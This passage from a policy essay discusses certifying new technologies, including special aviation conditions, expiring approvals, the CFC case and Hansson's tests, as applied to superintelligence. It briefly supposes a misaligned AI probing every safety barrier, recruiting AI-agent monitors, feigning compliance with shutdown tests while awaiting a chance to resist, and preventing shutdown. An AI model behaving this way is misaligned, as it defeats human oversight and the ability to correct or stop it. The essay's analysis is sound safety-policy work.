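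The last question matters most because a single cause can defeat every barrier, just as experts who share a source can all be wrong together. If four barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all four will fail together only once in 10,000 times. Adding a 1 in 100 chance of something that defeats them all raises the overall risk to slightly above 1 in 100.

AI barriers often share a weakness. The same company may write the software for all of them, or copies of a single model may monitor one another. A misaligned superintelligence, unlike a melting reactor core, would search for a way through every barrier. It could also try to recruit any barriers that were themselves AI agents.

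### Special rules for new designs

Under *14 C.F.R. § 21.16*, the US Federal Aviation Administration writes *special conditions* for an aviation product when a design feature is so novel or unusual that the existing standards are inadequate. These conditions must make the product as safe as the ordinary rules would make a conventional one. The British version, the CAA's *21.B.75 Special conditions*, also applies when the intended use is unconventional or when experience with similar products reveals a new hazard.

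A rule requiring a new review for unconventional uses would have been valuable for CFCs. When the gas moved from sealed refrigerators to spray cans, its use changed completely, but nobody had to apply for permission again. In AI, a certifier could require a new review when a company gives a chatbot control of a bank account, even if the model is unchanged.

But special conditions only prompt the regulator to think harder, and she still has to work out what could go wrong before she can write a standard against it. The developer also has an incentive to describe a new feature as a familiar one, as Boeing did when it pointed to the military tanker's record to support its software for the 737 MAX. And "as safe as a conventional one" has no meaning for superintelligence, because there is no conventional superintelligence.

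### Approvals that expire

An approval normally lasts until somebody gives a good reason to end it. If approvals expire, the developer has to make the case again or the product goes off the market. At each renewal, the certifier should ask how the product's use has changed, how many people now use it, and what researchers in other sciences have discovered since the last approval.

This would have been of limited help with CFCs. If the approval had come up for renewal every five years from 1935, the 1970 review would have found no description of how chlorine destroys ozone, and the 1975 review would have come a year after Molina and Rowland published one. But from the 1950s, each review would have recorded a large rise in production and new uses that released the gas directly into the air. A curious official might have paid somebody to find out where it was going, perhaps years before Lovelock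 did.

Renewal can become a formality. The European Union normally limits a pesticide ingredient's first approval to ten years, but it has often extended approvals because reviews were late. A certifier could prevent this by having approval end automatically when a review is late. That threat is credible only if society can manage without the product, which is more likely if a variety of technologies stay in use, as the European Environment Agency advises.

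For AI, the certifier could require the developer to switch the system off for a day at every renewal. This would test whether the switch works and how much customers depend on the system. With a superintelligence, even a successful test would prove little, because the system might allow the shutdown while waiting for a better opportunity to resist. If it could prevent a shutdown, letting its certificate expire would not stop it.

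### Does this amount to a permanent ban?

Nobody can prove that a technology has no unknown harms. Critics could therefore argue that these demands amount to a permanent ban, and they would be right if certifiers required such proof.

Most of the demands, however, are ones a developer can meet, such as expanding in stages, rehearsing a withdrawal or paying outsiders to look for flaws. The European Environment Agency says that admitting the possibility of surprise does not mean "blanket opposition to innovation". It also lists standards of evidence, from "scientifically based suspicion" and "reasonable grounds for concern" to the balance of evidence and proof beyond reasonable doubt. A regulator could order monitoring on suspicion, refuse a risky use on reasonable grounds, and still demand much stronger evidence before imprisoning anyone.

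The same range can apply to evidence of safety. If people can easily withdraw a product, a certifier may need only evidence that it is more likely than not to be safe. If they can't, the certifier might insist on evidence beyond reasonable doubt. Even that is less than proof, since juries using this standard convict people without ruling out every conceivable alternative.

In his work on nanotechnology, Hansson answers a related worry, that anyone could block anything by imagining a disaster. He uses the term *mere possibility argument* for the claim that nobody should take an action because it could lead to something terrible. Such arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a newly made pistol to his head for fun, somebody should warn him that it might be loaded, even with no reason to think so. But people could argue this way against almost anything, because almost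 any action could start a conflict that ends in war.

Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The *test of alternative causes* asks whether the bad outcome is just as plausible without the action. Almost any useful technology could widen the gap between rich and poor, so the fear that nanotechnology would do so is no reason to single it out. The *test of alternative effects* asks whether the action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. For example, a brain implant that might control people's behaviour might also let disabled people move again.

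The fear of losing control to a superintelligence easily passes the test of alternative causes, since losing control is much less plausible if nobody builds one. The test of alternative effects is harder to pass, because a superintelligence might also cure diseases or prevent a war, and supporters can reasonably say that these possibilities are just as important. People who died while humanity waited would miss those benefits, but humanity could still get most of them later, whereas it could not recover from extinction.

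A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, L the loss if it happens, and b the gain from releasing the system now instead of waiting. Releasing it now is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × b > p × L, which means p < b / (b + L)

If the loss is ten times the gain, the probability of the loss can be as high as 9 percent. If the loss is a million times the gain, its probability has to be below one in a million, and even a small chance of a flaw in the safety argument could push it above that.

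The result also depends on what people would learn by waiting. If research keeps revealing new mechanisms, releasing the system immediately gains little compared with releasing a safer one later. If research stopped producing anything useful, waiting would lose its purpose, and b would grow to include everything humanity would give up by never building the system. Defenders of a long prohibition therefore need to show that people would use the time well.

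At present, a certifier who applied these demands honestly would have to reject superintelligence while approving many weaker systems. She should also be able to say what would change her mind, such as good evidence that people could recover from the first serious failure, or experience with weaker systems and a convincing reason to think it would still apply to a stronger one. Either might take decades to get, and both might prove impossible. In that case the critics would be right that the ban was permanent in practice, but accepting weaker evidence would not make a mistake any easier to survive.
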